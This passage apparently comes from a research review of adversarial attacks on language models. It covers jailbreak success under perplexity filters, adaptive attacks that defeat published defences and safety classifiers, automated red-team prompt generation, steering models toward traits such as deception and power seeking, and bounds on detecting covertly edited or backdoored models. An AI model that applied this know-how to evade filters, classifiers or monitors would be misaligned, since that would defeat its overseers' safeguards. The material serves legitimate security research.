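In 2020, Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that an edit had preserved the meaning. Edits from two leading synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70, both below 4, which meant "agree".

They then kept TextFooler's search method and tightened its limits until the ratings reached about 4. They raised the minimum cosine similarity (which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way) from 0.5 to 0.9 for each swapped word and to 0.98 for whole sentences, and used a grammar checker to reject any swap that introduced an error. The table gives the success rate, in percent, against BERT classifiers on five datasets. The last three columns each show the effect of removing one of the new limits.

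| Dataset | Original limits | Tightened limits | No word limit | No sentence limit | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |

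Attack success fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. Most of the loss came from requiring edits to preserve meaning, especially the limit on how much each word's meaning could change. The grammar check lowered success by less than two percentage points. It may have had little effect because the other limits already allow only close synonyms, which rarely break the grammar, so it might reduce success more if used alone.

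The edits were also harder to spot under the new limits. On Rotten Tomatoes, people distinguished real texts from altered ones with 69.2% accuracy under the original limits and 58.8% under the new ones. Random guessing would give 50%.

Many of Guo and colleagues' edits would probably fail this standard too. Their reported average sentence similarities are mostly between 0.8 and 0.95, although different sentence encoders can give different values for the same pair.

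Loose limits also distorted comparisons between attacks. Judging by published success rates, TextFooler seemed to have a better search method than GeneticAttack. Under identical limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often (95.0% against 91.1% with the original limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% with the tightened ones), but it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

### Rewriting whole sentences

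Success rates under tight limits are low partly because swapping synonyms reaches only a small share of the possible paraphrases. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) trains a paraphrasing model to rewrite whole sentences. Training rewards the model for lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label, but gives no reward if the paraphrase breaks a hard limit on meaning, length or linguistic acceptability. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original paraphraser.

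For 85.5% of the film-review extracts, at least one of 48 paraphrases met the limits and fooled the classifier. TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% under the same limits and with a similar number of queries. A word-swapping attack that averaged 976 queries reached 93.9%.

These limits were much looser than the human-matched ones, with a minimum sentence similarity of 0.8. In a small human check on financial news, the original label was still correct for only 59% of the trained model's adversarial sentences, compared with 50% for the strongest word-swapping attack. The untrained paraphraser kept the label every time, but it succeeded about an eighth as often.

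The model also learned to exploit gaps in the limits by writing very short sentences or by softening a negative review with "nonetheless" at the end. Roth and colleagues had to add a rule against each.

### A fluency limit for jailbreaks

A jailbreak has to keep the harmful request, but the attacker can surround it with any other text. This mostly removes the requirement to preserve meaning, which weakened the synonym attacks so much, and leaves fluency as the main constraint.

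Boreiko and colleagues tested several attacks under the same fluency limit to measure how much strength the attacks lose. The limit uses bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring tokens, counted in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and code. They calculate the probability of a token given the one before it by dividing the pair's count by the first token's count. They add one to every pair's count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero.

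The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and computes the perplexity of the seven pairs of adjacent tokens in each window. It rejects a prompt if any window scores 38,276 or more, a threshold that passes 99.9% of windows from ordinary text. The filter also passed 99.9% of whole prompts from a separate set of everyday instructions.

This limit is lenient. A window would pass even if every pair had a probability of 1 in 32,000, the same as a uniform guess over Llama 2's vocabulary. A window can also pass with a very unlikely pair if the others are common enough. If six pairs have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the seventh has a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity is about 7,200 and the window passes. If two of the seven have a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity is about 52,000 and the filter rejects the prompt.

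Counting token pairs is a crude way to model language, but it has advantages over a neural network here. The score doesn't depend on which model is under attack, it takes only a table lookup to compute, and a researcher can see exactly which pairs raised it. Longer sequences worked less well because many of them never occur, even in a trillion tokens.

### What the attacks lost

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten open-weight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Starling and Vicuna families. Every model had the same safety instructions. A fine-tuned language model judged the answers and agreed with human graders on 92% of a sample of 2,000.

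Two of the attacks, PRS and GCG, optimise a string of tokens without regard to fluency. PRS makes random changes and keeps those that help, while GCG uses gradients to choose its changes. The other three are designed to produce readable text. AutoDAN evolves a passage with help from a language model, PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request, and BEAST builds a suffix from tokens to which the attacked model assigns high probability.

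The researchers first filtered the finished prompts of each attack. They then adapted the attacks so that each search discarded candidates that the filter would reject. The table gives average success rates over the ten models:

| Attack | No limit | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| GCG | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
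| PAIR | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

(The paper prints 0.09 for unadapted GCG, which is the sum of the ten rates. Their mean is about 0.01.)

The filter stopped nearly all the unadapted PRS and GCG prompts, but after adaptation PRS lost only 7 points and GCG only 4. PRS's success fell most on Llama 2 7B, from 0.82 to 0.63, and hardly at all on Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.97 to 0.96.

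On average, both adapted attacks also beat the three designed to be fluent. The lead was large for PRS but small for GCG, which did worse than AutoDAN on four of the ten models. The fluent attacks may also have been weak for reasons other than the fluency requirement. PAIR, for example, had only three rounds of rewriting in each of 20 conversations, and it used Mixtral 8x7B to write the text, a model far less capable than current ones.

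The adapted prompts still don't sound natural, so the small losses don't mean that natural-sounding jailbreaks are nearly as effective as unrestricted ones. On Llama 2 7B, adaptation lowered the median bigram perplexity of the PRS suffixes from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the filter's threshold. The suffixes contain more real words than before but still read as nonsense, because the search didn't select for fluency beyond what was needed to pass. The 7-point loss therefore measures only the effect of having to pass this particular filter.

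### A stricter filter and its side effects

A stricter threshold reduces attack success much further. Boreiko and colleagues varied the threshold in a smaller test on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests. Adapted PRS succeeded on 90% of them without a filter and 62% at the usual threshold. When the threshold let through only 95% of ordinary windows, PRS succeeded on about 25% at most.

Far more than 5% of ordinary users' prompts could fail, because a prompt fails if any one of its windows does. A 30-token prompt has 23 overlapping windows. If the windows failed independently, only 31% of such prompts would pass. The true share is probably higher, since overlapping windows tend to pass or fail together.

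Even the lenient threshold blocks a lot of ordinary text in some languages. The researchers translated the 300 requests, which are harmful but plainly worded, and recorded how many the filter rejected:

| Language | Rejected, % | Language | Rejected, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7 | Spanish | 26.3 |
| Hungarian | 60.3 | Turkish | 17.3 |
| Polish | 52.3 | Russian | 1.0 |
| Czech | 51.7 | English | 0.3 |
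| French | 37.7 | Japanese | 0.3 |
| German | 29.0 | Chinese, Korean | 0.0 |

The training text was officially English only, so it contained few examples of Finnish word endings. The rates for Chinese, Japanese and Korean are probably near zero because the tokenizer splits those scripts into a small set of common pieces. The researchers didn't test whether the filter would catch nonsense in those languages, and the low rates don't show that it would.

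Adapted PRS again succeeded on 62% of the 50 requests when the filter used the attacked model's own perplexity, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation because the model had to score every candidate. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a filter can look more secure than it is if researchers stop the attack at a fixed computing budget, since the attack may have failed only because it ran out of compute.

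### Why unadapted attacks make a filter look strong

Unadapted PRS prompts have very high perplexity because nothing in their objective discourages it. Blocking them with a filter therefore doesn't show that the attack has to produce strange text. In the PRS row, the filter appears to cut success from 0.89 to zero when tested only on existing prompts, but an attacker who knows about the filter still reaches 0.82.

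Other defences have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that rely on extra instructions in the prompt, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

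Those experiments deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, so they test whether a defence can be broken and don't measure how often ordinary attackers would break it. The gap can also be smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 11.5 points.

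### A penalty or a floor?

A fluency requirement can also make an attack stronger. Developers often red-team their own models, attacking them to find weaknesses before release. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write prompts that draw harmful answers from another model. They wanted many different attacks, so they trained the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, which comes from a classifier that rates the harmfulness of the exchange.

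The classifier gives gibberish a moderate, more or less random score, perhaps 0.2 to 0.3. Without a fluency requirement, the attacker learned to write gibberish to get these scores and found no successful attacks.

A common remedy is to multiply the reward by the prompt's probability under a reference model, usually the attacker before training. This produces the same kind of reweighting as the KL penalty on output distributions, strongly favouring text the reference model already tends to write. Suppose two equally harmful prompts have 20 and 40 tokens, and every token has a log-probability of −3. Their total log-probabilities are −60 and −120, so under the training objective the shorter prompt should be e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, times as common as the longer one.

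Kwon and colleagues replaced this penalty with a floor. They average the log-probabilities of a prompt's seven least likely tokens and set the reward to zero if the average is below a threshold. All other prompts keep their full reward. The best balance between success and variety came at a threshold of about −10, which allows those tokens to have a typical probability as low as about 1 in 22,000. Both prompts in the example are well above this threshold, so the attacker should write them equally often.

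The researchers also tried a floor on the log-probability of the whole prompt. They wrote 1,024 prompts with each version, grouped similar ones together and counted the distinct successful attacks:

| Fluency requirement | Earlier training method | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty towards the reference model | 14 | 20 |
| Floor on the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Floor on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

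Most of the improvement came from replacing the penalty with either kind of floor. Focusing on the least likely tokens helped further with the new training method but made no clear difference with the earlier one. In a separate comparison, the full new method's count had a standard deviation of about 13 over three runs, so a gap of two attacks is well within the variation between runs.

A floor on the whole prompt's log-probability is harder to meet as the prompt gets longer. With a threshold of −150, which Kwon and colleagues give as an example, a prompt that averages −3 per token fails once it exceeds 50 tokens. A floor on the least likely tokens avoids this problem but doesn't prevent repetition.

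The floor also has to be strict enough. With a floor of −20 or lower, the attacker again found nothing, as with no requirement.

Success rates alone would not have shown most of these differences. In the main comparison, an earlier method succeeded 94% of the time but found only about 18 distinct attacks, while the full new method succeeded 93% of the time and found 134. The full method also included other training improvements, so the floor doesn't account for the whole gain. The attacker and its main target were small, at 1.5 billion parameters each.

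### Fluent attacks on models from 2026

Many recent jailbreaks are already fluent, so a perplexity filter doesn't weaken them. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts in ordinary language, mostly from public sources, on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. They applied a perplexity filter at five thresholds. It flagged none of the 3,000 combinations of prompt, model and threshold, although about 11.5% ended in a successful jailbreak.

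The success rate without any defence was 13.3%. The filter blocked nothing, so it can't have caused the difference, which probably reflects variation between runs. The choice of model mattered far more. With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56. Nobody had adapted the prompts to the filter or to these models, and an attacker who did so would probably succeed more often.

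Readable prompts also get past commercial models' safeguards. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a jailbreak only when at least four of five judge models confirmed it. The best attack used a language model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal. It succeeded on 8.8% of the requests against Fable 5.1, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5, usually within one or two rewrites. The study did not run the same attack with and without a fluency limit, so these rates don't show how much strength an attacker loses by writing readable prompts.

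*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that requiring natural text weakens attacks only slightly when a language model is trained to write them. It compared the perplexity of each jailbreak prompt with the harmfulness of the answer. Below a perplexity of about 100, prompt perplexity was a poor predictor of whether the attack would fail, and some attacks worked at much higher perplexities. The answer's perplexity was a better predictor, because incoherent answers rarely contained anything harmful.

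## How much does output quality fall as an edit gets stronger?

A stronger edit produces more of the behaviour the adversary wants, up to a point, but it also interferes with the other things the model does. Most of the evidence comes from steering small open-weight models. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, and the coefficient that multiplies this vector sets the strength of the edit. Small coefficients often do little damage, but large ones ruin the text. The coefficient at which the damage starts depends on the model, the behaviour and the test.

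### Linear gains and quadratic losses

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved one bound on what steering gains and another on what it costs. Write r for the coefficient. The gain is a rise in the behaviour score B, which is the probability of an answer that shows the target behaviour minus the probability of one that doesn't. The cost is a fall in P, the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question. The main proofs treat answers of a single token and assume that:

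- the last activation before the logits moves by a distance λr, in proportion to the coefficient;
- on questions about the behaviour, each unit of that movement raises the logit of every token that shows the behaviour by at least Δ more than the logit of any token that doesn't;
- on unrelated questions, the movement shifts the logits of the T most likely tokens at random, with a standard deviation of σ per unit. These tokens hold all but a share ε of the probability.

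The first theorem uses the first two assumptions. If B₀ is the score without steering, then

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr/2 + artanh B₀)

The printed theorem omits the ½ that its proof produces. Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that is nearly straight in the middle, so the guaranteed score rises roughly linearly unless it starts close to −1. Equivalently, the odds of the target behaviour grow by a factor of at least e^(Δλr).

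The second theorem uses the first and third assumptions. With probability at least 1 − 2/T,

P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) α (1 − ε) (1 + λ²σ²β²r²/2)]

Here P₀ is the probability of the correct answer without steering, and β reflects how far the wrong answers' logits move relative to the correct answer's. The factor α, which is at most ½, reflects how evenly the wrong answers divide between those that rise and those that fall.

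The square appears because some wrong answers gain while others lose. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 and two wrong ones have 0.1 each. An edit raises one wrong answer's logit by x, relative to the correct answer's, and lowers the other's by x. Their weights become 0.1eˣ and 0.1e⁻ˣ. For small x these are about 0.1(1 + x + x²/2) and 0.1(1 − x + x²/2), so the x terms cancel and the wrong answers' total weight grows only from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.1x². Nothing cancels for the target behaviour, because the edit pushes all of its tokens the same way. In the next table, the same edit multiplies the odds of a behaviour that starts at a probability of 0.25 by eˣ:

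| x | Probability of the target behaviour | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.799 |
| 0.5 | 0.355 | 0.780 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.515 |

The gain is 24 times the loss at x = 0.1 but only 1.6 times at x = 2. Wolf and colleagues describe a range of small edits where the loss is small compared with the gain, as it is at x = 0.1.

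The 2/T exception covers cases in which the wrong answers all rise or all fall relative to the correct one. This happens half the time on a question with four options, so the theorem is weak for any single question. But Wolf and colleagues prove that average accuracy over many such questions falls towards 25%, the level of random guessing, as r grows without limit.

The second theorem gives an upper bound on helpfulness. This guarantees a minimum loss, but the real loss could be larger, so the theorem doesn't show that weak edits reduce quality only slightly. The bound is also too loose for weak edits. Since α is at most ½, it can't fall below P₀ until λσβr exceeds √2. The randomness assumption gives a better argument that weak edits reduce quality only slightly. If an edit is as likely to favour the correct answer as any other, the first-order changes cancel over many questions.

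Both proofs apply whether the target behaviour is good or bad. Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and the chat version towards them. In every case, a coefficient of 2.5 was enough to change the behaviour score from negative to positive. At that coefficient, the probability of correct answers on MMLU questions about law, genetics and computer science had not fallen far. Coding ability also peaked near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. They report similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

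The match in shape is weak evidence for the theory, because any smooth curve with its peak at zero looks like a parabola near the peak. The fitted parameter values agree less well with direct measurements. Fitting the behaviour curves required a Δλ between 0.5 and 3, while measuring the logits directly gave 0.1 to 0.4. For λσβ, the fitted values were 0.33 to 0.66 and the direct estimates 0.1 to 0.4. With the fitted values, the ceiling guarantees a loss only beyond a coefficient of about 2.1 to 4.3, roughly where the behaviour had already flipped.

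### What steering costs in open-ended text

Most uses of a language model require more than the single token needed to answer a multiple-choice question. When Macocco and colleagues steered models to write about a given concept, steering that worked on the base models made their text much less fluent and made them ignore their prompts. Of the three steering methods, CAA, which adds the average difference between activations on two sets of example texts, had the best balance between steering success and output quality.

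Steering hardly worked on the instruction-tuned versions. Most of the text was indistinguishable from the unsteered model's, so fluency stayed close to the maximum. Prompting and light fine-tuning were better than steering at introducing a concept, but every steering method was better at removing toxic language. Steering had some effect on toxicity even in instruction-tuned models.

Instruction-tuned models can be steered, since Wolf and colleagues steered a chat model towards harmful answers. The source of the steering vector may matter. Macocco and colleagues computed theirs from another model's sentences about each concept, whereas several studies that steer chat models successfully use the model's own answers under opposing instructions.

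*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) took that second approach with 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, adding each vector at layer 15. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 100. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour instead. Relevance to the user's question averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These averages cover all the trials, so a carefully chosen steering coefficient would probably do better.

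How well steering produced the behaviour depended on its type. Both columns are for Llama:

| Type of behaviour | Score when steered | Score when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or power seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply facts, which the model needs to play Marie Curie. Some harmful traits responded very strongly to steering. Hallucination scored over 60 points higher than under prompting, but the average advantage across misaligned behaviours was only about two points. The paper's results are not entirely consistent, since personality and misalignment traits peaked lower than stock characters in a separate sweep over coefficients.

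In that sweep, coherence and relevance fell steadily as the coefficient rose from 1 to 20. The trait usually strengthened at first, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient, and then weakened. Past that peak, an adversary who raises the coefficient loses both text quality and attack strength. The first theorem doesn't predict the trait's decline because tanh never decreases, but the theorem assumes proportional movement, which holds only for small coefficients. A grader also has trouble detecting a personality trait in incoherent text.

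The peak also depended on how many examples were used to compute the vector. For a "vegan" persona, vectors computed from more examples could be used with larger coefficients before quality collapsed. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045 over the 50 behaviours) between the gap separating the two sets of examples and how well a vector worked.

### Damage that benchmarks miss

Scores on standard benchmarks can stay nearly constant while the text becomes incoherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, towards and away from six personas, including "evil", "sycophantic" and "humorous". For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the answers were already incoherent. Perplexity under the unsteered model didn't reliably track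 the loss of coherence either. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell only after coherence did.

The length of the answer probably explains much of the gap. If an edit gave each token a 1% chance of sending the text off course, a one-token answer would be fine 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer only 13% of the time. This also weakens the practical case for the range of coefficients where Wolf and colleagues found little loss of helpfulness, because their main measure was MMLU, which needs only short answers. Coefficients in that range may already damage longer answers, although the same study's coding test, which needs long answers, gave a similar curve.

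The collapse in coherence also depended on the direction of steering. When Izawa and colleagues suppressed a trait, coherence held until they pushed well past the point of a neutral answer. When they amplified one, coherence fell at smaller coefficients and more steeply. They attribute this to steering the model away from anything it would normally write. An adversary who wants extreme behaviour may therefore lose more coherence than the symmetrical theory predicts, and measurements from steering towards good behaviour may understate that loss.

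### Adding a style to the logits

The same kind of trade-off appears when the edit goes into the logits. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tried to make TinyLlama-1.1B, a very small model, write like *Don Quixote*. The program counts how often each token follows the previous one or two tokens in the book, as well as how common it is overall, and changes the logits accordingly:

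new logit = old logit + s × Σ wₙ ln Pₙ(token | context)

The strength s runs from 0 to 1, and the weights wₙ are larger for longer contexts. At s = 0.1, average perplexity under the original model fell from 43.4 to 21.1, and the text moved closer to the novel's style. At s = 0.8, perplexity exceeded 1,500. No setting improved the style when news headlines or scientific abstracts replaced the novel.

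The early improvement may not mean much. Ahmed used 20 prompts, so if 43.4 and 21.1 are plain means, a drop of 446 in one output's perplexity would account for the whole difference. The printed examples suggest that a few outputs do dominate the average. One unedited story has a perplexity of 1.9, far below the average. The version edited at s = 0.8 has a perplexity of 2.1, even though it is a kitchen scene that keeps repeating itself. The passage with the lowest perplexity among the examples, 1.4, repeats the same memories of rain and waves until it reaches the length limit.

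The formula may also explain why more strength didn't bring more style. The program changes the logits only of tokens that the tables list for the current context, and the logarithm of a probability is never positive. As written, the formula therefore lowers the logits of tokens that the corpus uses and leaves the others alone. At full strength, a token that follows a given pair of tokens half the time in the corpus loses about 0.4 from that term, while a token that never follows them loses nothing. In the news experiment, the share of generated tokens that were common in the headlines fell from 83% to 45%, as expected if the edit pushed the model away from the corpus. If so, the results are better evidence of what happens when logits are disturbed than of whether word statistics can reproduce a style.

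The distance from the reference model stayed small throughout. Ahmed measured it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence that can't exceed 1 bit. Even at full strength, it averaged 0.064 bits per token or less. Text can still collapse when the average is this low, for two reasons. Ahmed's program always picked the most likely token, so a small shift in probabilities could change that token and the text that followed. And once a text is looping, the reference model also gives the loop's next token a high probability, so the two distributions become similar again.

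### Fewer heads, fewer tokens, or only up to a target

Several studies from 2026 try to produce the same behaviour with less damage to output quality. Izawa and colleagues suspected that adding a vector to the residual stream also amplifies material unrelated to the persona. They therefore traced the personas to three attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) in a single layer of each model, and steered only those heads.

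To compare whole trade-off curves, they computed the average trait score that each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For amplifying humour in Qwen, the usual edit to the residual stream scored 17.8 and editing the three heads scored 60.7. Across six personas in two directions, editing the three heads gave the best curve in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The exceptions on Llama were amplifications of harmful traits. For hallucination, for example, editing the residual stream just after the attention step scored 56.3, while editing the three heads scored 38.5. On Llama at least, an adversary would therefore gain least from the method in the cases that matter most for harm. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers.

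Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered a random share of the tokens instead of all of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering all of them. Changing emotional tone required steering more tokens, and 70% gave over 75% of the full effect. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered.

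It isn't clear that skipping tokens is better than using a shorter vector. Eshraghi and colleagues chose the vector's length for steering every token and kept it fixed, so steering half the tokens also halved the total amount of steering. If gains are linear in strength and quality losses are quadratic, spreading the same total evenly should reduce quality less. Compared with steering every token at full strength, steering half the tokens at full strength loses ½ as much quality, while steering all of them at half strength loses ¼ as much for the same gain. The 95% figure suggests that full steering had gone well past the linear range, to a point where extra strength adds little. They also found that the best vector length rises as the share of steered tokens falls, which fits the idea that the total amount of steering matters.

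A more selective approach is to measure each token's activation first. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers by their activations, then steered only the tokens on the dishonest side of its boundary. One version moves each of these tokens to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the boundary, so it moves by twice its distance from the boundary. If the boundary is at 0 and the target at 3, a token at 1 stays where it is in both versions. A token at −2 moves by 5 in the first version and 4 in the second, and a token at −0.1 moves by 3.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

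Herbster and colleagues tested larger models than most steering research uses, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, under system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive. On Llama, all three methods, including plain uniform steering, raised honesty scores to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence at 87 to 89. Coherence was high partly because the team considered only settings that kept at least 90% of a well-behaved model's coherence. The methods differed more on tests that weren't used to choose the settings. Uniform steering lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks and produced the most repetition over long conversations, while the reflecting version did best on both the benchmarks and repetition.

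The version with a fixed target still lost capability when it steered Llama towards honesty. Llama's activations for ordinary questions lie near or below the boundary, so this version keeps moving the activations of tokens that have nothing to do with dishonesty. The reflecting version barely moves an activation that is just across the boundary, which limits the damage when the boundary is badly placed.

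### Are answers obtained by attack less accurate?

Fluent text can still be wrong, and errors are hard to detect in answers to harmful requests. Few graders know whether dangerous instructions would work, and nobody knows how good the answer would have been without the safety training. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

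They used a system prompt or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models refuse questions on mathematics or biology. With the system prompt, the 70-billion-parameter version refused 99.6% of grade-school maths problems. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention bombs and other dangerous things, so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse. The strange wording might itself cause mistakes, so they also wrote a version of each problem with unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that version.

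They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and counted correct answers among the replies that weren't refusals. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

If a model normally solves 90% of the problems but solves only 72% of those it answers under attack, the tax is 20%, the relative drop in accuracy. The tax doesn't depend on how often the attack succeeds, so a jailbreak that often fails still has a tax of zero if the answers it does get are as accurate as the model's normal ones.

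The tax varied enormously between attacks with similar success rates. Showing the model many examples of compliance barely reduced its accuracy. Attacks that use another language model to rewrite the request did the most damage, removing up to 92% of the accuracy on maths. One of these, PAIR, succeeded just as often under the fluency filter that Boreiko and colleagues tested, because its prompts already read naturally. A natural prompt therefore doesn't indicate that the answer will be good. The near-zero tax of the best attacks also shows that training the model to refuse had left its underlying ability almost intact.

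Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five benchmarks in biology and other sciences. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of the jailbreaks disguised the text with some form of code. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning before each answer, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference arose because the weaker models often failed to read the disguised question at all.

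The two studies' results can't be compared directly. None of the 28 jailbreaks needs a language model to write it, so Zhu and colleagues left out the type of attack that reduced accuracy the most in 2025. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best, as a determined adversary would, but this raises the scores a little through luck. The comparison between the Claude models is more reliable because each faced the same attacks.

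Performance fell more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. Averaged over the models, it fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and by 12.0% on a test of biological knowledge. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because it rests on only five benchmarks. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, some of the attacks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%, so losses on longer work may not be as small as those on multiple-choice questions.

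The strongest attack was an exception to most of this. It automatically searches for text that gets past the separate classifiers Anthropic uses to block dangerous exchanges, and it leaves the question unchanged. On the three models with those classifiers, it evaded them in 92% to 100% of tests and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Versions that evaded the classifier more thoroughly didn't reduce accuracy any further.

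The number of tokens an attack added to the prompt was the best simple predictor of lost accuracy across all the jailbreaks, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The prompt's perplexity added no significant information once Zhu and colleagues controlled for length. GCG caused almost no loss of accuracy on any of the models.

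## Does staying close to the original distribution make an edit undetectable?

If an edit keeps the output distribution close enough to the original, it is hard to detect from one response with any detector. Detection becomes easier as the observer collects more responses, and the protection covers only the prompts and sampling settings for which the distributions stay close. How much it helps therefore depends on whether the observer sees a single text, has a copy of the reference model, or can query the system repeatedly.

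### The ceiling for one response

A detector gives each text a score and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Flagging a text is an event like any other, so at any threshold the share of edited texts that the detector flags can exceed the share of unedited texts it flags by at most the total variation (TV) between the two distributions. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, apply this cap at every false-positive rate from 0 to 1 and add up the area under the resulting curve:

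AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The bound holds for every possible detector. Pinsker's inequality lets us apply it to a limit on KL divergence, because TV is at most √(KL/2), whichever distribution comes first in the KL divergence. A limit of 0.02 nats per response gives a TV of at most √0.01 = 0.1, so the best detector's AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. If the observer accepts false alarms on 1% of unedited responses, the detector catches at most 11% of the edited ones.

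Even the best detector may fall short of this ceiling. In the three-token example where an edit adds 2 to C's logit, TV is 0.332 and the AUROC ceiling is 0.777. An observer who sees one token does best by flagging every C, which gives an AUROC of 0.666.

Few of the limits in published attacks are tight enough to give this kind of guarantee. Over a 200-token response, 0.02 nats is 0.0001 nats per token, less than the 0.0006 to 0.0008 that Wu and Xu measured at the first token when they changed only the number format. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* sets a limit of 0.01 nats per token, which would allow 2 nats over 200 tokens. For 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives only that TV is at most 1, which is true of any two distributions.

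### How the guarantee fades with repetition

If an observer collects independent responses, their divergences add up. With 0.02 nats per response, the ceilings rise like this:

| Responses | Total divergence, nats | TV at most | AUROC at most | Share caught at 1% false alarms, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.766 | 33% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 51% |
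| 50 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.957 | 72% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

With 100 responses, the limit guarantees nothing. This doesn't prove that a detector would succeed, but a simple approximation suggests it would. If the evidence from each response (the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two models) is roughly normally distributed, the best detector's AUROC is 0.56 with one response, 0.67 with ten and 0.92 with a hundred.

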